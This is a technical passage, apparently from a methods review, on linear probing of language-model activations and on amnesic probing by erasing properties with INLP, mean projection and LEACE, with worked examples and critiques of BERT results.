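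The probe's capacity is harder to work out. The paper gives the loss as average cross-entropy plus α‖w‖² and the search range for α as 0.25 to 32, but it doesn't give the chosen values or how α maps to the software's own setting. Suppose the standardised activations have a variance of 1 along some direction. If the formula describes the software, the small-weight approximation implies that the probe keeps at most a third of its weight along that direction. If the software instead adds (α/2)‖w‖² to the total loss over roughly 80,000 training sentences, the probe keeps at least 99.8 per cent. The published range could therefore describe a heavily regularised probe or one with almost no regularisation.

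Memorisation is unlikely to explain the success on new benchmarks, because the test sentences contain different kinds of errors from the training sentences. However, the paper has no control task and no baseline using an untrained network or static word vectors. It does include probes on randomly chosen neurons, and their fairly good scores show that the signal is widely spread. But those neurons come from the same trained network, so the scores don't show how much of the signal the network had to learn.

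Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report more about their probes' capacity in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They saved activations while a model reasoned step by step, then copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. If the answer was then correct, they labelled the activation "recovering". Linear probes predicted this label with an AUROC that averaged 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B across 25 tasks.

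A probe could score well here by detecting an activation's position, because activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between activations and labels. They trained control probes on the shuffled labels, using the same folds and, in each fold, the penalty chosen for the real probe. Average selectivity, here the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's, was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, and it was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task.

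Reusing the penalty is sensible because it holds the probe's capacity fixed. But the best penalty for the real labels may be too weak for the shuffled ones, in which case the control probe would fit noise and underestimate how well position alone can predict the label. A second control with its own tuned penalty would test this, as would a table of success rates by position. The shuffle also breaks the link between questions and labels, so a probe that detected easy questions would have high selectivity too.

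The study also shows why reporting the spread in scores is not enough when a probe's direction matters. The median standard deviation of the AUROC between folds was only 0.011. But the median cosine between the two least similar of each probe's five weight vectors was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen. The corresponding median for the difference between the class means was 0.99.

Three more papers from 2026 describe their probes in detail. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. and colleagues, 2026) studied how Google's Gemma-4-12B processes speech. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests before the model wrote any of it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues,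 2026) tracked what probes could decode as two language models learned. The five papers in the table have unusually detailed protocols, so they are not a representative sample.

| Paper | Penalty | Control | Baseline | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Qiu and colleagues | Searched on a development set; chosen values not given | None | Random neurons; sentence probability | Confidence intervals on each benchmark |
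| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Nested search; chosen values not given | Two controls for position, same penalty | None | Spread over five folds |
| Rahul and colleagues | Fixed at C = 1 | Shuffled labels, same penalty | Input layer; most common class | Spread over five folds, one seed |
| Di Cicco | Nested search; most common choice given | None | Prompt length | 50 random splits |
| Wang, Mallinar and colleagues | Fixed weight decay of 0.0001 | Random label per word or word sequence, same penalty | Model after one training step | Three seeds, averaged |

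The first four papers in the table give no training scores, effective degrees of freedom or learning curves for their probes.

Rahul and colleagues' probes for whole recordings had about 3,700 training examples with 3,840 numbers each, so they could have fitted any labels. Their result for the speaker's gender is still convincing, because the probe achieved a macro F1 of 0.998 on speakers absent from its training data. Their controls used shuffled labels, which cannot show whether a probe memorised words.

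For their largest tasks, C = 1 corresponds to an α of about 0.000008. With regularisation this weak, the result may depend on when training stops, and they stopped after 1,000 steps. They acknowledge that some control scores varied because of the optimiser. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, shows how to rule out such dependence. All 840 of its candidate fits met a convergence criterion, and refitting the 120 selected probes to a stricter tolerance changed each validation AUROC by less than 0.1 points.

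Di Cicco had 444 programming tasks, and each activation had 2,560 numbers. Before fitting the probe, he kept only the principal directions that account for 95 per cent of the variance, but he does not report how many he kept. The settings chosen most often included C = 0.001, the strongest penalty he tried, so a stronger one might have worked better.

He reports an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008, but that interval reflects only how the score varied between splits of the same 444 tasks. With 178 passes and 266 failures, a standard approximation puts the uncertainty from the choice of tasks at about ± 0.035. The probe would still score far above the 0.657 obtained from prompt length alone.

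The results from Wang, Mallinar and colleagues show that a control score also depends on how the data are split into training and test sets. For parts of speech, the two sets share words, as in Hewitt and Liang's experiment. For statistics such as how often one word follows another, no test sequence appears in the training set, so memorising training sequences does not help the probe. The selectivity values for the two kinds of task should therefore not be compared directly.

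### If the aim is to measure total information

Barez and colleagues recommend the least expressive probe unless there is a good reason to add complexity. Pimentel and colleagues, however, argue for unlimited probes. Their argument implies that researchers who want to estimate the total information in the activations should report a probe's capacity but not limit it. High accuracy on a control task does not count against a probe used for this purpose, because its held-out cross-entropy still gives a valid lower bound on the information.

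Researchers with this aim still need several items from the list, and also the label entropy, which the bound depends on. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probes for the answers to 191 multiple-choice questions whose four answers are not equally common. The label entropy is 1.267 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and treating the answers as equally common would have raised the estimated information by 0.119 nats.

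A decoder with more capacity can also give a worse estimate when it is trained on limited data. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) states that a stronger decoder can only recover more, never less, but this is true only of the best possible decoder in a larger family. In the invented example, the labels have an entropy of 1 bit, so A's cross-entropy gives a bound of 0.67 bits and B's gives only 0.29. Someone measuring total information would prefer A, despite its stronger penalty.

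Reporting results for probes of several capacities can help readers judge both the total information in a representation and how easily it can be extracted. They can use the probe with the lowest held-out cross-entropy, if the paper reports it, to estimate total information, and check how small a probe can be before its score drops to judge ease of extraction. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on models that control robots, trains probes with hidden layers of different widths on both real and shuffled labels. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) lists accuracy alongside the number of parameters in each probe.

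## Amnesic probing: erasing a property to see whether behaviour changes

Many probing papers show that a property is readable and conclude that the network uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a direct test of this inference in *Amnesic Probing*. They erase the property from the activations, run the rest of the network on the edited activations, and measure how much worse it does its task. Their results for BERT show that a readable property can have almost no effect on the output, but the evidence for some of their other conclusions is weak.

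### From readable to used

Neuroscientists make the same inference when they train linear classifiers on brain scans. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call it the "decoder's dictum": if a classifier can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. The usual justification is that the brain reads its own signals much as a linear classifier does, so it could use whatever the classifier finds.

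Ritchie and his co-authors reject the dictum because researchers rarely know what information the classifier relied on. For example, classifiers decode the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from an area called MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode this direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

The inference from readable to used is more plausible for artificial networks than for brains. A brain scan combines the activity of many neurons, but a probe receives exactly the same numbers as the next layer. Like a linear probe, the next layer begins by computing weighted sums of those numbers, so later layers can also read a property that a linear probe can read. If the property helps with the task, as part of speech helps to predict a word, training has probably made them use it.

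This argument shows that the network could use the property, but the next layer's weights may ignore the direction the probe found. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, where h₂ encodes whether a word is a noun, and the next layer computes only 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe on the activation will identify nouns perfectly, but changing h₂ will never change the output.

Sometimes a property that a probe can read is also one the model uses. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found that linear probes on BERT could remove nearly all uncertainty about whether a noun or verb was singular or plural. It then tested for use by intervening on the activations, rather than treating the probe results as proof. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports that the linear encoding of the subject's number determines the verb's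 form.

### Properties that the training task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built the counterexample that Belinkov's review describes, in which a network has no reason to learn the property. Their networks decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. MultiNLI, the standard dataset for this task, has 392,702 training pairs. The researchers kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task.

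They trained one set of networks on these pairs and another on an equally large random sample of MultiNLI. They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences. They repeated the experiment with pairs in which every subject was singular, and again with singular objects. These are the probes' accuracies, in per cent, for a network that averages the activations of all the words in a sentence:

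| Property | Trained on a random sample | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Across the four types of network tested, holding the property constant never reduced the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that carried the property differed between the training and test sets.

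Much of the information came from GloVe, the static word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, accuracy for tense fell from 82.48 to 61.40 per cent. Holding tense constant still made little difference in networks with random starting vectors (63.07 per cent, compared with 63.75 on a random sample).

A simpler experiment used strings of the letters a, b and c. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to this task, yet probes detected it well above chance. The probes did worse on networks with smaller activations, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information the task doesn't require.

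These experiments show that using the property did not help the networks during training, but not quite that the networks' answers are independent of it. A network trained only on the past tense has never learned to ignore tense, so its answers might change if it met a sentence in the present. The filtering was also imperfect, because the researchers' rules for labelling tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89 per cent of the time. Their probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the results are not strictly about linear probes. Despite these limits, a probe's score is still not enough to infer that a network uses a property, because the score hardly changed when the researchers removed the benefit of using it.

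A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, but the failure of a linear probe on a middle layer does not show that the model cannot use the information. The next layer may be able to compute what the probe cannot read, as in the example with "good" and "not". Elazar and his colleagues therefore go too far when they state that the model cannot use the information at all if a probe does no better than chance.

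### Erasing a property by projection

Elazar and colleagues erased properties with iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to remove information such as gender from representations of text. The whole test has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along the classifier's weight vectors. This projects the activations onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.
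3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and remove its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier scores within one percentage point of the majority baseline.
5. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the network and compare its predictions with the original ones.

For a probe with a single weight vector w, the projection in step 2 is

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

Suppose that w = (3, 4) and b = −7, and that a positive score means "noun". The activation of a noun is (2, 1), so w·h = 10 and its score is 3. The activation of a verb is (−1, 2), so w·h = 5 and its score is −2. Since w·w = 25, the projected activations are

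noun: (2, 1) − (10/25)(3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6)

verb: (−1, 2) − (5/25)(3, 4) = (−1.6, 1.2)

Both now have w·h′ = 0, so the probe gives both a score of −7 and classifies both as verbs. But the two activations still differ, and a new probe with weights (4, −3) separates them, giving the noun a score of 5 and the verb −10. Projecting again removes this direction too and turns both activations into (0, 0), which erases the property along with all the other information in them.

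Real activations have many more dimensions, but one projection is rarely enough for them either. In the earlier example of two directions with different amounts of noise, the best probe was about 92 per cent accurate. After that probe's direction is removed, a new probe can still reach about 83 per cent, because most of the difference between the class averages lies in other directions.

INLP hides a property only from linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues ran it for 35 rounds on the GloVe vectors of words associated with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent. Later layers of a network may likewise be able to recover a property that INLP has erased from an earlier layer.

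### Two controls

A network may do worse after an erasure simply because it has lost dimensions. The random-direction control tests for this by removing the same number of random directions. If that harms performance as much as erasing the property does, the experiment provides no evidence that the network uses the property.

This control matches the number of directions removed but not how much the activations vary along them. Removing a third of all dimensions at random removes about a third of the total variation on average, while INLP's directions may account for much more or much less. Elazar and colleagues also tried a harsher comparison, using INLP to erase the labels that Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns to words at random. This damaged BERT's predictions more than removing random directions did, but less than erasing the real properties. They consider the comparison unsuitable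 because erasing those labels removes word identity, which BERT needs to predict words. The objection is fair, but part of speech also depends heavily on the word, so some of the damage from erasing it may also come from lost word identity.

The gold-label restoration control tests whether the erasure removed more than its target. Elazar and colleagues attach the correct label, encoded as a vector of 32 numbers, to each edited activation and retrain the output layer. If BERT's original accuracy returns, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy; otherwise, the erasure must have destroyed something else. They call this a selectivity control, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.

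The retrained output layer may learn a new way to use whatever remains in the activations, which weakens the evidence from a successful restoration. Retraining it on the edited activations without the labels would show how much of the recovery comes from the labels. The labels can also add information the network didn't have before. When Elazar and colleagues added them to intact activations and retrained, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above the original.

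### BERT with the word in view

BERT's training task is to fill in words hidden by a special mask symbol. Elazar and colleagues tested a version with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation, first on ordinary text with no masks. BERT can then see the word it has to predict, and it got about 94 per cent of words right. The researchers erased six properties from the final layer's activations, one at a time. Coarse part of speech has 12 classes and fine part of speech has 45. Dependency labels are relations such as subject or object, and named entities are people, places and the like. The last two properties are whether a word begins or ends a phrase. All columns except the number of directions are in per cent:

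| Property | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal | After restoring gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.44 | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.22 | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.76 | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 86.09 | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
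| Phrase start | 59.25 | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 58.51 | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

The clearest positive results in the table are for coarse part of speech and named entities. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by about 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. Erasing named entities lowered accuracy by about 11 points, compared with 1.4 for random directions. In both cases, restoring the labels raised accuracy above its original level.

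By contrast, erasing phrase boundaries slightly improved word prediction, even though a linear probe detects phrase starts with 85 per cent accuracy, almost 26 points above the baseline. BERT's output layer evidently doesn't need phrase boundaries here. This isn't very surprising, because BERT only has to reproduce a word that is already in its input, and information about where a phrase begins shouldn't help with that.

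The result for dependency labels is hard to interpret. The erasure removed up to 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random also ruined the model's accuracy. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.78 per cent, so the erasure must have destroyed information other than the dependency label.

The result for fine part of speech looks much stronger, with a gap of 44 points between erasure and random removal, but it depends on how many rounds INLP runs. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) had to remove 765 directions with INLP instead of 585, and random removal then did more damage than erasure. Methods that erased the property while removing less did show an effect.

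### BERT with the word masked

Masking is closer to what BERT learned to do, because it has to work out the hidden word from the context. Without any erasure, it guesses about 57 per cent of the masked words. The researchers repeated the experiment in this setting, again with the final layer's activations:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal | After restoring gold labels |
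|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.19 | 820 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 20.46 |
| Fine part of speech | 78.32 | 675 | 6.01 | 24.69 | 59.51 |
| Coarse part of speech | 84.40 | 240 | 33.28 | 54.55 | 66.49 |
| Named entity | 90.68 | 95 | 48.39 | 56.88 | 60.35 |
| Phrase start | 85.53 | 35 | 56.89 | 57.46 | 60.97 |
| Phrase end | 83.21 | 52 | 56.19 | 57.27 | 60.80 |

Removing coarse part of speech or named entities again has a much larger effect than removing random directions. Removing phrase starts or phrase ends now has a small effect, about 0.6 and 1.1 points respectively beyond the random control.

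The dependency result is uninformative. Removing 820 random directions from a space of 768 dimensions leaves nothing, so every activation becomes zero and BERT predicts the same word everywhere. INLP seems to have had the same effect, because it produced the same accuracy (4.67 per cent) and the same KL divergence from the original predictions (7.77). Dobrzeniecka and her colleagues got the same two figures when they removed 900 random directions. If nothing is left in the activations, the 20.46 per cent accuracy after restoration is how often the retrained output layer can guess a word from its dependency label alone.

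Restoration is also harder to interpret when the word is hidden. After Elazar and colleagues used gold labels to restore coarse part of speech, BERT predicted 66.49 per cent of words correctly, almost 10 points more than before the erasure. The probe could read that property correctly only 84 per cent of the time, so the gold labels probably added information that BERT had lacked. Some of the recovery may come from this added information and not from reversing the erasure.

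The best evidence that the erasure hit its target comes from the kinds of mistakes BERT made. These are the results for some word classes after the researchers erased coarse part of speech, in per cent:

| Word class | Before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 78.01 | 4.28 | 72.94 |
| Determiners | 82.29 | 16.64 | 83.53 |
| Particles | 96.40 | 18.74 | 95.71 |
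| Verbs | 46.72 | 34.99 | 44.85 |
| Nouns | 42.91 | 34.26 | 38.94 |

English has only a few determiners, so knowing that a missing word is a determiner nearly identifies it, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands of candidates. If a model relies on part of speech, erasing that information should therefore reduce its accuracy most on determiners and conjunctions, as it did for BERT. BERT also began to replace such words with nouns and verbs, for example "and" with "rotate". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of predictions that a tagger classed as nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982. General damage to the activations would not obviously produce this pattern, and random removal barely changed accuracy on determiners and particles.

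Erasing only the distinction between one class and all the others reduced accuracy much less. Accuracy over all words fell from 56.98 to 51.04 per cent when the distinction between determiners and other words was erased, and to 55.79 per cent when the one between nouns and other words was erased. The noun result was barely below the random controls, which ranged from 56.05 to 56.49 per cent.

### Erasing at earlier layers

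These results concern the last step, in which BERT turns its final activations into a word. A property that is useless there may still matter earlier, so Elazar and colleagues also erased properties at each layer and ran the remaining layers on the edited activations.

When the word was not masked, later layers often rebuilt the erased property. Erasing coarse part of speech in one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only about 6 to 13 points, while erasing it higher up lowered their accuracy by about 17 to 46 points. When the word was masked, later layers recovered less of the property after early erasures. Probes on later layers scored only 33 to 42 per cent after coarse part of speech was erased at layer 2.

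Later layers can recover an erased property because INLP leaves nonlinear traces of it. The researchers also did not edit the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, so attention could draw on those. If erasing a property in an early layer leaves the output unchanged, this is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property, since later layers may have recovered it.

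The layers where a property was easiest to read were often not the ones where erasing it most affected word prediction. With masked words, erasing coarse part of speech had the greatest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. With the words visible, probes were more than 80 per cent accurate at every layer, but the effect peaked at layer 11, where erasure lowered word-prediction accuracy by 41 points. For phrase boundaries, the effect on masked words peaked at layers 5 to 7, which supports the researchers' suggestion that BERT has finished using phrase boundaries before its last layer. Comparisons between properties and between the two settings are less reliable, because the number of directions removed also varied.

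*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found an extreme form of the same mismatch in Chameleon-7B, which processes both text and images. The probe was 100 per cent accurate at all 32 layers, so its accuracy could not be used to predict where intervening would have the most effect. The effect was concentrated in a few layers and was strongest at layer 5.

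### Does probe accuracy track importance?

Elazar and colleagues conclude that a property's probe accuracy does not correlate with its importance for word prediction. They report a rank correlation of 8.5, evidently in per cent (0.085), with a p-value of 0.871. A high p-value is not evidence that two quantities are unrelated, especially with only six properties. A rank correlation across six properties has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and a confidence interval for their correlation would run from about −0.8 to 0.8.

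The estimate also depends on how you measure both quantities. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy of the six properties, but always answering "not a named entity" is already right for 86 per cent of words, so the probe adds only 7 points. Dependency labels have the greatest measured importance, but most of that damage also occurs when random directions are removed. Correcting for either problem changes the correlation in the unmasked setting considerably:

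| Measure of readability | Measure of importance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Fall in word prediction | −0.09 |
| Probe accuracy | Fall beyond the random control | 0.58 |
| Probe accuracy minus majority baseline | Fall in word prediction | 0.77 |
| Probe accuracy minus majority baseline | Fall beyond the random control | 0.52 |

The first row shows the published correlation with its sign reversed, because it measures accuracy lost rather than accuracy remaining. None of the four correlations is statistically significant, so the data do not establish that readable properties tend to matter more. They also give no reason to believe that readability and importance are unrelated.

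One clear counterexample is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee use, so the claim does not depend on a correlation. Phrase starts are a counterexample, at least for BERT's final step. A probe identifies them with accuracy about 26 points above the baseline in both settings, but erasing them lowers BERT's prediction accuracy by less than a point in one setting and not at all in the other. The experiments also support the claim that BERT's final step depends on coarse part of speech and, to a lesser extent, on named entities, or on something closely tied to them. They support no conclusion about dependency labels. They also do not support ranking the properties by importance, which Elazar and colleagues explicitly decline to do because each erasure removed a different number of directions.

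Two studies from 2026 reach the same negative conclusion for newer language models by removing much smaller pieces of the activations. Both split the activations into many features and test which ones a probe relies on and which affect the output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), removing features that contributed only to the probe's score never changed the top prediction of Llama-3.2-1B, while removing features that contributed only to the output always did. This difference is partly a result of the method, which had already sorted the features by whether they contributed to the output.

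Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that detects true statements in the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The features most closely aligned with the probe's weights overlapped by only about 12 per cent with those most important to the model. Removing the features that the probe and the model shared flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe used flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The probe's direction therefore contained some features that the model used, but its weights alone did not reveal which ones.

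## Whether erasure removes the right thing

For amnesic probing to show that a network uses a property, the erasure must remove that property and little else. INLP trains a probe to decide what to remove, and a probe can rely on features that merely correlate with the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for a perfect score. Removing the probe's direction then damages features that the task needs, and the fall in performance looks like evidence that the network used the property. Newer erasers do less damage because they don't rely on a trained probe, but they don't solve every problem.

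### Why a probe uses features it doesn't need

The proof concerns a maximum-margin probe, which is what logistic regression without a penalty approaches on separable data. It makes four assumptions:

1. Each activation consists of two separate sets of numbers. One set depends on the property, and the other contains the features for the network's main task.
2. The property's own numbers are enough for a linear probe to label every training example correctly.
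3. Among the training examples closest to the boundary of the best such "clean" probe, the task's numbers also separate the two values of the property.
4. The boundary passes through the origin.

Under these assumptions, the maximum-margin probe always gives some weight to the task's numbers. To see why, tilt the clean probe by a small angle θ towards them. Its new score is

cos θ × (score from the property's numbers) + sin θ × (score from the task's numbers)

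For a small θ, cos θ is only about θ²/2 below 1, while sin θ is about θ. The closest examples therefore gain more from the second term than they lose from the first, so they move further from the boundary. Some of the other examples may move closer to it, but they started far enough away that they don't limit the margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one, although both are 100 per cent accurate.

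The third assumption concerns only the examples nearest the boundary, so a correlation across the whole dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to hold. The assumption is easy to satisfy in high dimensions. By Cover's count, if the task is represented by more numbers than there are examples nearest the boundary, those numbers can usually separate these examples whatever their labels are.

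### Gender and profession in two dimensions

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with gender and profession. In this version with invented values, the first number of each activation encodes profession (1 for surgeons, −1 for nurses) and the second encodes gender (positive for men, negative for women). The last column shows the effect of mean projection, a newer method explained below.

| Person | Activation | After removing the maximum-margin direction | After mean projection |
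|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.81, −0.14) |
| Male surgeon | (1, 3) | (−0.4, 0.2) | (0.49, −0.08) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 0.8) | (−1.30, 0.22) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −2) | (1.6, −0.8) | (1.30, −0.22) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0.2) | (−0.81, 0.14) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −3) | (0.4, −0.2) | (−0.49, 0.08) |

A clean gender probe would use only the second number. The people closest to its boundary are the male surgeon at (1, 1) and the female nurse at (−1, −1), each at a distance of 1. These two also differ in profession, so the third assumption holds. The maximum-margin probe has weights in the ratio 1:2, which tilts it by 27 degrees and increases the smallest distance to 1.34.

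Suppose the network classifies profession by the sign of the first number. It gets all six people right and ignores gender. After the projection it gets one male surgeon and one female nurse wrong, so its accuracy falls from 100 to 67 per cent. The projection has mixed gender into the number that encoded profession. The three surgeons had the same first number before, and now they have 0.4, −0.4 and 1.6. A new probe can still recover gender for four of the six people, so INLP would run a second round and turn every activation into (0, 0).

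The gold-label restoration control would not detect this mistake after the first round. A retrained output layer could add 1 to the first number for men and subtract 1 for women, and the signs would then give all six professions correctly again. The labels restore the accuracy by undoing the mixing, so the restoration can succeed even if the network never used the property.

### Erasing a property from a classifier that ignores it

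Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on classifiers they had trained to ignore the property being erased. In one experiment, the classifier detected whether a sentence contained a number word such as "fifteen", and the property to erase was sentence length. They trained the classifier on sentences that all had the same length label, so length could not help it. They then froze the classifier and ran INLP on datasets in which the number-word and length labels matched to different degrees.

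An ideal erasure would not have affected this classifier. With INLP, its accuracy eventually fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, at every degree of correlation, and fell faster when the correlation was stronger. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because when the labels matched in 80 per cent of the examples, the classifier had already become more sensitive to length by the time its accuracy began to drop. Changing the length of a sentence then changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

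They repeated the test with RoBERTa on MultiNLI, where the task was to detect contradictions and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". After INLP, a classifier that had not used negation again did no better than guessing, except when the contradiction and negation labels were uncorrelated.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing will indicate that a model uses a property when it does not. The random-direction control would probably not have prevented this error on MultiNLI. The damage there depended on the correlation, which suggests that INLP was removing features useful for the task, and removing random directions would be less likely to affect those features.

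The lemma may not apply directly to real probes, which are rarely maximum-margin probes because researchers penalise the weights or stop training early. But INLP also failed in the experiments, which did not depend on the lemma's assumptions.

### Erasing the difference between class means

A maximum-margin direction depends only on the examples at the edges of the two classes. Mean projection, introduced in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), uses every example instead. It removes the direction δ from one class's average activation to the other's, so that the two averages coincide. With n classes, it removes n − 1 directions.

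In the example, the average man is at (1/3, 2) and the average woman at (−1/3, −2), so δ is proportional to (1, 6). This is only 9 degrees from the pure gender direction. After mean projection, the profession classifier is still correct for all six people, although its scores now vary with gender.

On static word vectors, Haghighatkhah and colleagues hid gender from linear classifiers with one mean projection, where INLP needed 10 to 15 projections. Distances between INLP's edited vectors also agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, but adding random projections after mean projection produced the same improvement. This suggests that much of what INLP does in its later rounds has little to do with gender. Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, because a few extreme examples can pull a class average away from most of the class.

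Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that equal class means are exactly the right condition. If all classes have the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss. The main step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average score:

average loss within a class ≥ loss at (w·(class mean) + b)

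If the class means are equal, the score on the right is the same for every class, so a constant probe that gives every input this score has a loss no higher than the original probe's. Conversely, if the means differ, a probe can reduce its cross-entropy by putting a small weight along the difference.

Many edits make the class means equal, and LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change to the activations among all linear edits with a constant term. For two classes, with μ as the overall mean and Σ as the covariance matrix of the activations (assumed invertible here), the edit is

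h′ = h − s(h) δ, where s(h) = [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The score s increases by exactly 1 from one class mean to the other, so subtracting s(h)δ makes the means equal. Any linear score with this property would do the same, and mean projection uses a simpler one. LEACE uses the one with the least variance, because unnecessary variation in s moves the activations further. In the example of the six people, the two methods give nearly identical results.

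Researchers who steer language models often delete a difference-of-means direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that when the activations have a mean of zero and equal, uncorrelated variation in all directions, this edit is also the smallest one that works. Real activations are usually far from meeting this condition.

The guarantee applies to convex losses such as cross-entropy, not to accuracy. In the example, the class means are equal after mean projection, but the rule "positive first number means man" is still right for four of the six people. A probe trained with cross-entropy would give everyone a probability of 50 per cent, so it would not find this rule. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the means, so a linear probe on new data may do slightly better than a constant.

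### The 2025 replication

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' six tests, using all three erasers. The table shows the percentage of visible words BERT predicted correctly after each edit to its final layer. The first number in each cell is for erasing the property, and the second is for removing the same number of random directions. Without any edit, BERT scored 94.12.

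| Eraser | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.05 / 12.31 | 12.31 / 56.47 | 61.92 / 89.65 |
| INLP, replication | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.6 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link for those two. INLP removed so many directions (779 for dependency labels) that both comparisons were as uninformative as the original test of dependency labels, so neither is evidence that BERT does not use the property.

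Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and in every case erasing the property did more damage than removing random directions. This result supports the original conclusion that BERT's final step depends on parts of speech, or on something closely tied to them. It is also the first usable evidence about dependency labels.

The effects are smaller with the newer methods. Erasing coarse part of speech originally lowered accuracy by 28 points more than random removal did, but that difference is now 7 and 4 points. The effect of fine part of speech shrinks from 44 points to 28 and 23. Dependency labels had seemed the most important property, but fine part of speech now has a much larger effect than they do. The results are similar for masked words, where the effect of coarse part of speech falls from 21 points to 8 with mean projection and 6 with LEACE.

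Even the new numbers do not measure how much BERT uses a property, because the size of the effect depends on how the eraser changes the activations as well as on the property. Both methods are designed to hide the same linear information, yet for dependency labels one lowers accuracy twice as much as the other. The reported figures come from a single run, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that other runs gave similar results.

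The pattern across word classes is better supported. After mean projection erased coarse part of speech, accuracy on determiners fell from 88 to 21 per cent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 54 to 49. This matches what Elazar and colleagues found with INLP. However, the sample seems small, because all the determiner percentages are consistent with a total of 34 words.

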